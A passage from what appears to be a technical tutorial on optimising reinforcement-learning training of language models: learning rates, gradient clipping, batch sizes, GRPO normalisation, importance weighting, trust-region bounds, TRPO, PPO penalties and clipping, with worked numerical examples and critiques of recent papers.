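SGD needed a learning rate of 0.1, which is 100,000 times AdamW's. To explain the difference, Mukherjee and colleagues computed each parameter's effective learning rate, η/√v, in an AdamW run. These rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100, and most were between 1 and 10. (Dividing 10⁻⁶ by an ε of 10⁻⁸ also gives 100, so ε was probably limiting the steps of the parameters with the smallest gradients.) In the sweep, SGD learned too slowly at 0.01, reached similar rewards at 0.1 and 1, and crashed at 10.

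Their explanation for SGD's success is less convincing than the result. They found that √v varied 22 times less across parameters in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, and inferred that parameters hardly need separate learning rates. But this absolute spread would shrink if all the gradients were smaller, and the effective rates still differed a thousandfold. They also found that the current gradient was nearly perpendicular to the accumulated momentum (a cosine similarity of −0.007, against 0.997 in supervised training), and attributed this to the changing policy. Noise alone could produce the same result, because independent random vectors in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

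Comparisons between optimisers depend heavily on how well each one's learning rate is tuned. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices, on tasks with many steps. In one comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, Muon with a high learning rate learned earlier, but over the whole run it nearly tied with a tuned AdamW.

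The size of a step also depends on which parameters are trained. LoRA freezes the model and trains a pair of small matrices beside each large one, and their width is called the rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) tested a range of learning rates for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. With one common initialisation and a fixed multiplier on the small matrices, the best rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halved it. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports that the learning rate is decisive for stability with methods like LoRA.

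### Capping the gradient's length

Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold c:

g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Gradient-norm clipping limits the gradient's length without changing its direction. It differs from PPO's clipping, which acts on the probability ratios of individual tokens, and from gradient-norm regularisation, which adds a penalty on the gradient's length to the objective and is discussed later in connection with over-optimisation.

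With plain SGD, the cap directly limits the step to η × c. With Adam, it mainly protects against outliers, because Adam cancels any factor that shortens every gradient equally. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been steady at 1 and one unusual batch produces 25. Adam's step rises from η to about 2.7η. The outlier also raises v, which decays slowly, so later steps are about a fifth too short for hundreds of updates. If clipping cuts the outlier to 5, the step is only 1.4η and v barely changes.

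### Batch size and updates per batch

A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy. Lambert suggests 256 to 1,024 prompts and considers larger batches one of the easiest ways to stabilise training. But a larger batch means fewer updates for the same number of samples, so the learning rate has to rise to compensate.

Under Adam, the learning rate η should grow roughly as the square root of the batch size. While the gradient is mostly noise, √v is about as large as the noise, so quadrupling the batch halves both. Because Adam divides by √v, this doubles the useful part of each step. But the run makes a quarter as many updates, so each must contribute four times as much progress, and η has to double to make up the difference. Plain SGD does not divide by √v, so η would have to quadruple.

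*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested the square-root rule with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. The baseline used a batch of 128 prompts and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the experiments varied the batch from 64 to 4,096 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. With the learning rate scaled by the rule, the learning curves for 64 to 1,024 prompts nearly coincided when plotted against the number of samples. When the rate stayed at 10⁻⁶ instead, the run with 256 prompts fell behind. The rule should fail once the batch is so large that the gradient is mostly signal, because √v then stops shrinking as the batch grows.

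Splitting a batch has the opposite effect. By the same reasoning, if the gradients are mostly noise, DeepSeek's 16 updates per rollout move the model about as far as one update on all the data at four times the learning rate.

Trainers can also pass over the same samples more than once. Lambert gives two to six passes as typical for PPO. Two passes over a batch split into four parts make eight updates. A second pass moves the model further but adds no information about the reward, and it repeats the first pass's sampling errors instead of averaging them out.

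### Lowering the learning rate to prevent collapse

In *Beyond Precision* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. They made one update per batch of 64 prompts and capped the gradient's length at 1, but with a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 4B model still collapsed after around 300 steps. The gradient had been growing, although it should shrink as a model fits its training problems, so they concluded that noise was coming to dominate it.

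They use a standard inequality to explain why a lower rate helps. Leaving out a term for systematic error, it guarantees that one plain gradient step improves the expected reward by at least

η × (1 − Lη/2) × ‖∇J‖² − (L/2) × η² × variance

on average, where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For small η, halving the rate halves the progress but cuts the noise term to a quarter.

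The rate that maximises this bound is 1/L multiplied by ‖∇J‖² / (‖∇J‖² + variance). In the toy example with one sample and a baseline of 0.3, the squared gradient is 0.077 and the variance is 0.074, so the best rate is about half its noise-free value. If the squared gradient later falls to a tenth of that and the variance stays the same, the best rate drops to 9% of the noise-free value. The inequality doesn't apply exactly to Adam, but Adam also keeps changing the parameters when only noise is left, so decreasing η helps there too.

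A constant learning rate of 10⁻⁷ kept training stable but slowed early progress. Zhang and colleagues therefore started at 10⁻⁶ and halved the rate at regular intervals, down to a minimum of 10⁻⁷. To choose the interval, they looked for a sudden jump in average response length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000.

| Model | Length jump | Interval between halvings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
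| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 125 steps | stable |
| | | 204 steps | stable, slightly better |
| | | 250 steps | collapsed later |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 160 steps | best |
| | | 204 steps | accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition declined |

The schedule stabilised both models and raised their peak validation accuracy. It also worked with a finer-resolution number format, which had not prevented the collapse by itself. The evidence for the recommended interval of 1.8 times the step at which length jumps is much weaker, since the interval was fitted to two related models on one dataset. A correction for small differences between the generation and training software also prevented the collapse in one variant, and adding the schedule improved accuracy further.

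### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO computes each advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one success in eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38.

| Successes in 8 | Reward minus mean (success, failure) | Standard deviation | GRPO advantage (success, failure) |
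|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, 0 | 0 | no signal |
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1 |
| 7 | +0.125, −0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 | 0, none | 0 | no signal |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by 8. Some programs divide by 7 instead, which makes the advantages about 6% smaller. Programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation so that uniform groups give 0 rather than an error.

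If the program divided all advantages in a batch by the same number, Adam would cancel most of the effect. GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by a different number, which changes the prompts' relative weights. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises this as a bias towards questions that are very easy or very hard. In the table, the division multiplies advantages by 3.0 for groups with one or seven successes and by 2.0 for groups with four. In a group of 64 with one success, it multiplies them by 8.1.

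Whether this is a flaw depends on the objective. In large groups, a prompt with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient of p by this gives the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p), so GRPO in effect maximises a different function of the success rate. The gradient of p is already small when p is near 0 or 1. In the toy model, B's entry is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01 before the division, and 5 times as large after it. Giving more weight to hard problems is a reasonable goal, and the logarithmic objective in the previous section also does this. The extra weight on problems that the model has nearly solved is harder to defend. For example, if seven of eight responses pass and a checker wrongly rejects the eighth because of its format, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

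Graded rewards have a related problem. If a reward model scores four responses 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if one had succeeded and three had failed. The 0.01 difference may be measurement error, but it gets as much weight as a real difference would.

### Averaging over responses, prompts or tokens

The program still has to combine thousands of token terms into one gradient. The original GRPO objective averages them over the tokens of each response and then over responses. In a group of eight responses with one success, two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −0.38. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0038 in the short answer and −0.00038 in the long one.

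For a single update, this is the same as giving the whole short answer an advantage of −0.0038 and the whole long one −0.00038. The long wrong answer has the higher advantage, so probability shifts from short wrong answers to long ones. Among correct answers, probability shifts toward short ones because they get a larger positive weight. Lambert's warning that averaging per response can push a model away from long answers therefore applies only to correct answers.

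*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) instead divides by the total number of tokens in all responses to a prompt. DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, averages over tokens. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length. The next table compares each token's weight, before multiplying by the advantage, in a batch of two prompts with two responses each. The first prompt's responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and the second's have 2,000 each.

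| Averaging | 100-token response | 1,000-token response | 2,000-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 0.00250 | 0.00025 | 0.00013 |
| Per prompt | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.00013 |
| Per token over the batch | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Fixed constant of 2,000 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |

Averaging per prompt treats responses to the same question alike, but it gives each token less weight when the question draws long responses. The last two methods weight all tokens equally, so within one batch their gradients point in the same direction. The derivation of the policy gradient gives that direction too, because it sums over tokens without dividing by length. A long response contributes more terms to the gradient, but those terms don't favour long responses unless the reward does. Lambert's concern that averaging per token favours verbose answers is therefore mostly misplaced.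 The fixed constant also has the advantage that a token's weight doesn't fall when the responses in its batch are unusually long.

Liu and colleagues call their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It removes both the division by length and the division by standard deviation, which leaves the group-mean estimator from the previous section. They also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided by response length, even though PPO's objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

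To test the change, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot separate their effects, though only one of them involves length. ScaleRL, a larger study covered in a later section, found that averaging and normalisation mostly change how efficiently a model learns.

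Liu and colleagues argue that the GRPO objective may have caused part of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length during training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, response length and reward also grew. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

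## Keeping the new policy near the old one

The learning rate and the optimiser control how far an update moves the parameters, but an update of the same size can change the model's output a lot or hardly at all. For example, a model might choose between two tokens and give the first a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. Raising θ from 0 to 1 moves this probability from 0.5 to 0.73. Raising it from 6 to 7 moves it from 0.9975 to 0.9991, a change about 150 times smaller.

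Small changes also add up over a response. Suppose an update moves 0.1% of the probability at every token. We can pair the old and new models' random choices so that they pick the same token 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, they produce the same response only about 37% of the time.

A program that reuses its samples for several updates gets no feedback on a bad step, because it doesn't generate new responses that would reflect it. When the toy model samples the wrong answer C, one update with a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 0.3 lowers the probability of the correct answer, B, only from 0.30 to 0.29. Repeating the same calculation on this sample for a total of ten updates lowers B to 0.09 and raises A to 0.91. A is just as wrong as C, but nothing pushes its probability down because the program never samples it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization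 Algorithms*, which introduced PPO, that repeated steps of this kind are not well justified and often lead to destructively large updates.

### Importance weighting

After the first update, the batch contains responses in the old policy's proportions. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each sample by the probability ratio:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) × R(y) = Σ π_old(y) × [π_θ(y) / π_old(y)] × R(y) = E_old[ρ(y) × R(y)]

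Here ρ(y) is the ratio for the complete response, and E_old is the average over responses from the old policy. The formula is exact if the old policy gives every response a nonzero probability. If the toy policy moves to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), B's ratio is 0.5/0.3, and the new expected reward is 0.3 × 0.5/0.3 = 0.5.

The weight also limits the damage in the example above. As C becomes rarer, its weight falls from 1 to about 0.2, so the tenth update is much smaller than the first. As a result, B ends at 0.23 instead of 0.09.

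The probability ratio between the new and old policies is extremely noisy for a long response. Suppose every token is a choice between two options and an update shifts the odds from 50–50 to 55–45. Each token's ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9, and its average square is 1.01. The ratio for 1,000 tokens is the product of 1,000 such ratios, so its average is still 1, but its average square is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. By a common rule of thumb, a million responses weighted by these ratios contain about as much information as 48 unweighted ones.

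### The surrogate objective

Most methods avoid this product by giving each token only its own ratio, ρ_t. The resulting surrogate objective is

L(θ) = E_old[Σ_t ρ_t × A_t]

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = E_old[Σ_t ρ_t × A_t × ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

At the old policy, every ratio is 1, so the surrogate's gradient equals the earlier policy gradient. At any other policy, the exact gradient would multiply each term by the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of its token ratios. The surrogate uses only token t's ratio, so it ignores how the update has changed the probabilities of the other tokens.

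A two-token response is enough to show the effect. Suppose each token is either X or Y, and the reward is 1 if exactly one of them is X and 0 otherwise. The policy has one parameter, p, which is the probability of X at each position, and the old policy has p = 0.4. The true expected reward is 2p(1 − p). The surrogate, shifted by a constant to equal the true expected reward at the old policy, is 0.48 + 0.4 × (p − 0.4).

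| p | Total variation at each token | Surrogate | True expected reward | Slope of surrogate | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.4 | −1.6 |

The two slopes agree only in the first row. Beyond p = 0.5, the surrogate keeps rising while the true reward falls, and an optimiser that maximised only the surrogate would go to p = 1, where the true reward is 0. The reward here is perfectly accurate, so the error comes entirely from evaluating a new policy with an old policy's samples, not from over-optimising a flawed reward.

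### The performance-difference identity

Kakade and Langford published an exact formula for the difference between two policies in 2002. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, restate and prove it. For a response with one reward at the end, it reads

J(π) − J(π_old) = E_π[Σ_t A_old(y_t)]

where A_old(y_t) is the amount by which choosing token y_t raises the expected reward if the old policy writes the rest. The proof takes two lines. Each advantage is the old policy's expected reward after the token minus its expected reward before it, so adding them up along a response cancels everything except the final reward minus J(π_old). Averaging over responses from the new policy then gives the difference.

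The average is over the new policy's responses, which the program has not sampled yet. The surrogate replaces the new policy's frequency of each partial response with the old policy's. In the two-token example with p = 0.9, the new policy's first token has an average advantage of +0.1. Its second token has an average advantage of +0.5 after Y and −0.5 after X, because in that case the old policy would probably have finished correctly with Y.

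The new policy starts with X 90% of the time, so the true change is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.3. The old policy started with X only 40% of the time, so the surrogate gives 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.2. The two sums have the same advantages and differ only in the weights on the contexts.

### How wrong the surrogate can be

For small steps, the surrogate's error grows with the square of the change in the policy. The trust-region paper explains this by pairing the two policies' random choices, as above, so that they disagree at any step with probability at most α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement, so it can be wrong only when the policies disagree at least twice, which happens with probability proportional to α².

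Schulman and colleagues turned this into a bound for tasks that go on indefinitely:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4εγ / (1 − γ)² × α²

Here L includes the constant that makes it equal to J at the old policy, ε is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and α is the largest total variation between the two policies in any context. The discount factor γ is below 1 in such tasks. The right-hand side equals J(π_old) when the policy doesn't change, so a step that raises the right-hand side must also raise the true reward. With exact advantages, an algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every step would never make the policy worse.

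The formula fails for language models because they normally use γ = 1, which makes the denominator zero. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for responses of at most T tokens without discounting:

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L′(π) − 2ξT(T − 1) × D²

L′ is the surrogate's predicted improvement, ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D is the largest total variation at any token in any context. To derive the error term, Qi and colleagues first write the surrogate's exact error as

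E_old[R(y) × Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) × (1 − ρ_{t+1:T})]

where ρ_{t+1:T} is the ratio for everything after token t. The average size of ρ_t − 1 is twice the total variation at that token, so at most 2D. The average size of the other factor is twice the total variation over the rest of the response, which is at most 2(T − t)D because the differences at single tokens can at worst add up. Multiplying these and summing over all positions gives 4ξD² × T(T − 1)/2, the term in the bound.

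With one token, the error is zero, as expected, since importance weighting is exact for a single action. With the example's two tokens, the bound is 4D² and the actual error is 2D². The surrogate predicts an improvement of 0.4D when p increases, so the bound guarantees an improvement for D below 0.1. In fact, p can increase by up to 0.2 before the reward falls below its old value.

### The guarantee for long responses

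For responses of realistic length, the bound permits almost no movement. Let T = 1,000 and ξ = 1, and suppose we accept an error of up to 0.1:

2 × 1,000 × 999 × D² ≤ 0.1, so D ≤ 0.00022

No token's probability may change by more than about 0.02% of its value in any context. This limit is nearly inversely proportional to length, so at 10,000 tokens it drops to 0.002%. Even within the limit, the reward is guaranteed to rise only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 0.1.

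Actual training runs are far from this. Qi and colleagues' DPPO algorithm blocks updates that push a token further once its estimated total variation exceeds 0.15 or 0.2, depending on the experiment. With D = 0.15 and 1,000 tokens, the error term is about 45,000, although the expected reward cannot change by more than 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theory therefore supports limiting the change in the policy, and limiting it more strictly for longer responses, but it doesn't guarantee that the thresholds used in practice are safe. Nor does it show that they are dangerous, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every small deviation combines with later ones to do as much harm as possible.

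The experiments are better evidence that some limit is needed. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. They made four updates per batch. Importance-weighted policy gradients without a trust region collapsed, even with a very small learning rate, while DPPO came close to 100%. The collapse was partly due to a mismatch between the programs that generate text and those that train the model, which a later section covers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reusing samples.

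The same paper offers an alternative bound based on the average divergence:

J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L′(π) − 4ξ × D̄

D̄ is the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and then averaged over responses from the old policy. Qi and colleagues call D̄ an average token-level divergence, but they do not divide by the number of tokens. The proof is the same, except that it uses the fact that total variation never exceeds 1 instead of the bound on the rest of the response.

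Qi and colleagues describe this bound as tighter for long responses, but it is not always tighter. If every token shifts by the same amount D, then D̄ is T × D, and keeping the error to 0.1 at 1,000 tokens requires D to be below 0.000025, which is nine times stricter than the bound based on the maximum requires. The average-divergence bound is tighter only when D exceeds 2/(T − 1), or about 0.002, and at that point both bounds allow an error of about 8. It helps much more when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If one token shifts by 0.02 and the others don't change, this bound gives 0.08, and the one based on the maximum gives 799.

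In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for bounds that grow more slowly with response length. In their example of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677. One of their alternatives limits the shift in context using the divergence between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses, so it grows only in proportion to length. They say their method enables the first non-vacuous guarantees for long responses, but their best bound in this example is still between 4.1 and 8.2, while the maximum reward is 1. The method might give a meaningful guarantee with smaller divergences, but these would again be far below those normally used in training.

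The derivation also shows that a change at token t contributes in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come, so a shift at the first of 1,000 tokens can contribute 999 times as much as the same shift at the second-to-last. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore allow less change early in a response and also cap the weighted average change over everything written so far. Setting that cap to half the single-token limit halves their error bound. This hardly matters for a bound in the thousands, but allowing less change early makes sense, and they report higher scores on competition mathematics than methods with a uniform limit.

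### A hard constraint: TRPO and the natural gradient

The bound suggests subtracting a penalty from the surrogate, but Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty coefficient from the theory would make steps very small. Their algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization or TRPO, instead maximises the surrogate under a constraint:

maximise L(θ) subject to average KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) ≤ δ

KL divergence was chosen because it controls total variation, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Total variation is the same in both directions, so KL(π_θ ‖ π_old) would work too, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

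To find the step, TRPO approximates the surrogate by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic. If Δ is the change in the parameters and g is the gradient, the problem becomes

maximise g · Δ subject to ½ × Δᵀ F Δ ≤ δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes affects the policy's probabilities. The solution is

Δ = √(2δ / (gᵀ F⁻¹ g)) × F⁻¹ g

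The direction F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. The ordinary gradient solves the same problem with the constraint ½ × ‖Δ‖² ≤ δ, which limits distance in parameter space. Multiplying by F⁻¹ shortens the step along directions where changing the parameters changes the policy a lot, and lengthens it along directions where it changes the policy little.

In the toy example, the ordinary gradient for the three logits is (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03). The natural gradient is (−0.3, 0.7, −0.3), which is each response's reward minus the average. It removes the probability factor that made A's logit fall six times as fast as C's. With δ = 0.01, the formula multiplies this direction by 0.31, and B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The step's actual KL divergence is 0.0104, slightly above the limit, because the quadratic is only an approximation. TRPO therefore uses a line search to shorten the step until it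 satisfies the constraint and improves the surrogate. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined performance.

Earlier natural-gradient methods multiplied F⁻¹g by a fixed step size, while TRPO fixes the KL divergence. The difference mattered on simulated robots, where a natural-gradient method with a tuned step size learned the easier tasks but could not make the hopping and walking robots move forward. TRPO learned all the tasks.

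TRPO departs from the theory by constraining the average divergence instead of the maximum. The average can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in a rare context, as Li and colleagues prove with a simple counterexample. Schulman and colleagues could test a constraint on the maximum only on the small problem of balancing a pole on a cart, where the policy learned somewhat more slowly than with the average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that limiting the average also limits how much a step can reduce performance in the worst case.

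The main obstacle for language models is the memory and computation required. F has one row and one column per parameter, so it is too large to store for a model with billions of parameters. TRPO avoids building F by solving for the direction iteratively, but this takes ten iterations, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. The TRPO paper reduced this overhead by using only 10% of the data for those calculations. The largest networks it trained to play Atari games had 33,500 parameters.

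### A penalty towards the old policy

PPO was designed to get most of TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps. One of its two versions subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

L(θ) − β × average KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)

A single penalty weight β rarely suits a whole run, so the program adjusts it. After each round of updates on a batch, it measures the divergence from the old policy and compares it with a target. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles for the next batch, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. The old policy changes with every batch, unlike the reference policy, whose penalty a later section covers.

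PPO's other version clips the probability ratio to a set interval around 1. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | interval of ±0.1, ±0.2, ±0.3 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
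| KL penalty, adjusted β | target of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| KL penalty, fixed β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62 to 0.72 |

Scores differ far more between having some limit and having none than between the limiting methods, although the version with no limit has a negative score only because it did very badly on one task. Clipping has the best single result, but the ranges overlap and the policies were networks with only two layers of 64 units, so the table is weak evidence about which limit suits a language model.

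Clipping and KL penalties are closely related. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective if its coefficient varies from sample to sample, and the two versions gave indistinguishable learning curves on five robotics tasks. But *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping doesn't formally define a trust region. A sufficiently strong KL penalty implies some limit on the average divergence, whereas clipping only removes certain incentives to move further from the old policy.

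### The ideal penalised step

If we could set the probability of every response directly, a penalised step would have an exact solution. For this we take the divergence in the other direction, with the new policy first, as *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) does. For one prompt, the problem is to maximise

Σ π(y) × R(y) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_old)

where η is 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. Define a candidate policy

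π*(y) = π_old(y) × exp(η × R(y)) / Z

in which Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = (1/η) × [log(π*(y) / π_old(y)) + log Z]. Substituting this for R(y) in the objective, the terms with π_old cancel and leave

(1/η) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*. The best new policy is therefore π*, the old policy times exp(η × reward), rescaled. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards doesn't change π*, because the baseline cancels when we divide by Z.

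In the toy example with η = 1, B's weight is 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, and A and C keep their weights of 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing by the total of 1.515 gives probabilities of 0.396 for A, 0.538 for B and 0.066 for C. The ratio of A to C stays at 6 to 1 because they have the same reward.

The step multiplies B's odds by 2.718 whatever its starting probability. If B had started at 1%, the step would have raised it to 2.7%, whereas an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would have left it at about 1.0%. For a policy with a separate logit for every response, the natural-gradient step is the same as the ideal penalised step, because adding η times the reward to each logit multiplies each probability by exp(η × reward).

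PPO's penalty puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, which leads to a different formula, π_old(y) / (η × (λ − R(y))), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the same example, this formula gives B a probability of 0.548 instead of 0.538, so the order makes little difference for a step of this size.

A penalty towards the old policy slows training but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move. Two ideal steps with η = 1 multiply the original policy by exp(2R), the same as one step with η = 2. After ten steps with η = 1, B's probability is about 0.9999.

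The ideal step is an example of mirror descent, a general optimisation method. Each step of ordinary gradient ascent maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus 1/(2η) times the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance. The expected reward is already linear in the probabilities, with R(y) as the coefficient of response y's probability, so using KL divergence as the distance gives exactly the problem above.

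### Fitting the step by regression

A language model has no separate setting for the probability of each response, and Z is a sum over far too many responses to compute. But the formula for π* says what the log-ratio of any sampled response should be:

log(π*(y) / π_old(y)) = η × R(y) − log Z

We can therefore treat the update as a regression problem and train the model to match these log-ratios on its samples, once we have dealt with the unknown log Z.

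REBEL, which Gao, Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes log Z by comparing two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt. Both have the same Z, so it disappears from the difference. The loss is

[(1/η) × (log ρ(y) − log ρ(y′)) − (R(y) − R(y′))]²

averaged over pairs, where ρ is again the whole response's probability ratio to the old policy. With η = 1, a pair of B and A is fitted perfectly when B's odds against A have risen from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.36, which are the odds in the ideal step.

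The Kimi team at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a related method for its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in 2025. It derives the same ideal policy but replaces (1/η) × log Z with R̄, the average reward of the responses sampled for the prompt. Its loss for each response is

[R(y) − R̄ − (1/η) × log ρ(y)]²

Differentiating this, and leaving out a constant factor, gives an update of the form introduced earlier, with a weight of

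w = R(y) − R̄ − (1/η) × log ρ(y)

on the gradient of the response's log-probability. For the first update, log ρ is 0 and the weight is the group-mean advantage, so the method starts out as ordinary REINFORCE with a baseline. As the response's probability approaches its target, the weight shrinks to zero, and if the probability overshoots, the weight changes sign and pulls it back. The surrogate objective has no such built-in stopping point.

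The average reward approximates (1/η) × log Z well only when η is small. In the toy example, the average reward is 0.3, while the exact value is 0.311 for η = 0.1 and 0.416 for η = 1. Using the average reward with η = 1 would make the three target probabilities add up to 1.12, so no policy could match them all. REBEL avoids this error but, like the group baselines, needs at least two responses with different rewards to learn which one to prefer.

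If the model can match the target log-ratio of every response, regression also has the right solution without importance weights, because the best fit is the same whichever policy supplied the samples. But a real model shares its parameters between all responses and is trained on only a few of them, so it can fit the samples while the probabilities of other responses change. Both losses also depend only on the log-ratio of the complete response, which is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If one token becomes 20 times more likely and another becomes 20 times less likely, the two changes cancel, so a response can meet its target exactly even though the policy has changed drastically at both tokens.

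## Clipping the probability ratio: PPO and GRPO

Most language-model trainers use the clipped version of PPO, which limits what each token can add to the surrogate objective instead of subtracting a penalty. The objective is

L(θ) = E_old[Σ_t min(ρ_t × A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t)]

The clip function leaves the ratio ρ_t alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that interval. A typical ε is 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. (This ε is unrelated to the constant in Adam.)

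### When the gradient vanishes

When a token's advantage is positive, its term in the objective rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat. When the advantage is negative, the term rises as the ratio falls to 0.8, then stays flat as the ratio falls further. The term's gradient is zero in both flat regions.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Weight on ∇log π_θ |
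|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The first and last rows show why the formula takes a minimum. In both, the ratio has left the interval in the wrong direction, with a good token now less likely or a bad one more likely. If the objective used only the clipped term, it would be flat there too, and further updates could not correct the mistake.

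Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, combine these cases into one expression:

∇L(θ) = E_old[Σ_t M_t × A_t × ρ_t × ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

The mask M_t is 0 if A_t > 0 and ρ_t > 1 + ε, or if A_t < 0 and ρ_t < 1 − ε. Otherwise it is 1. The ratio therefore determines, through the mask, whether a token contributes to the gradient, and it also scales the gradient of the tokens that do.

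Clipping doesn't limit the probability ratio when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely. If other changes to the model raise such a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.03, the ratio multiplies its advantage by 30. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extra bound for negative advantages, which earlier researchers introduced and the verl library adopted.

### Clipping over several updates

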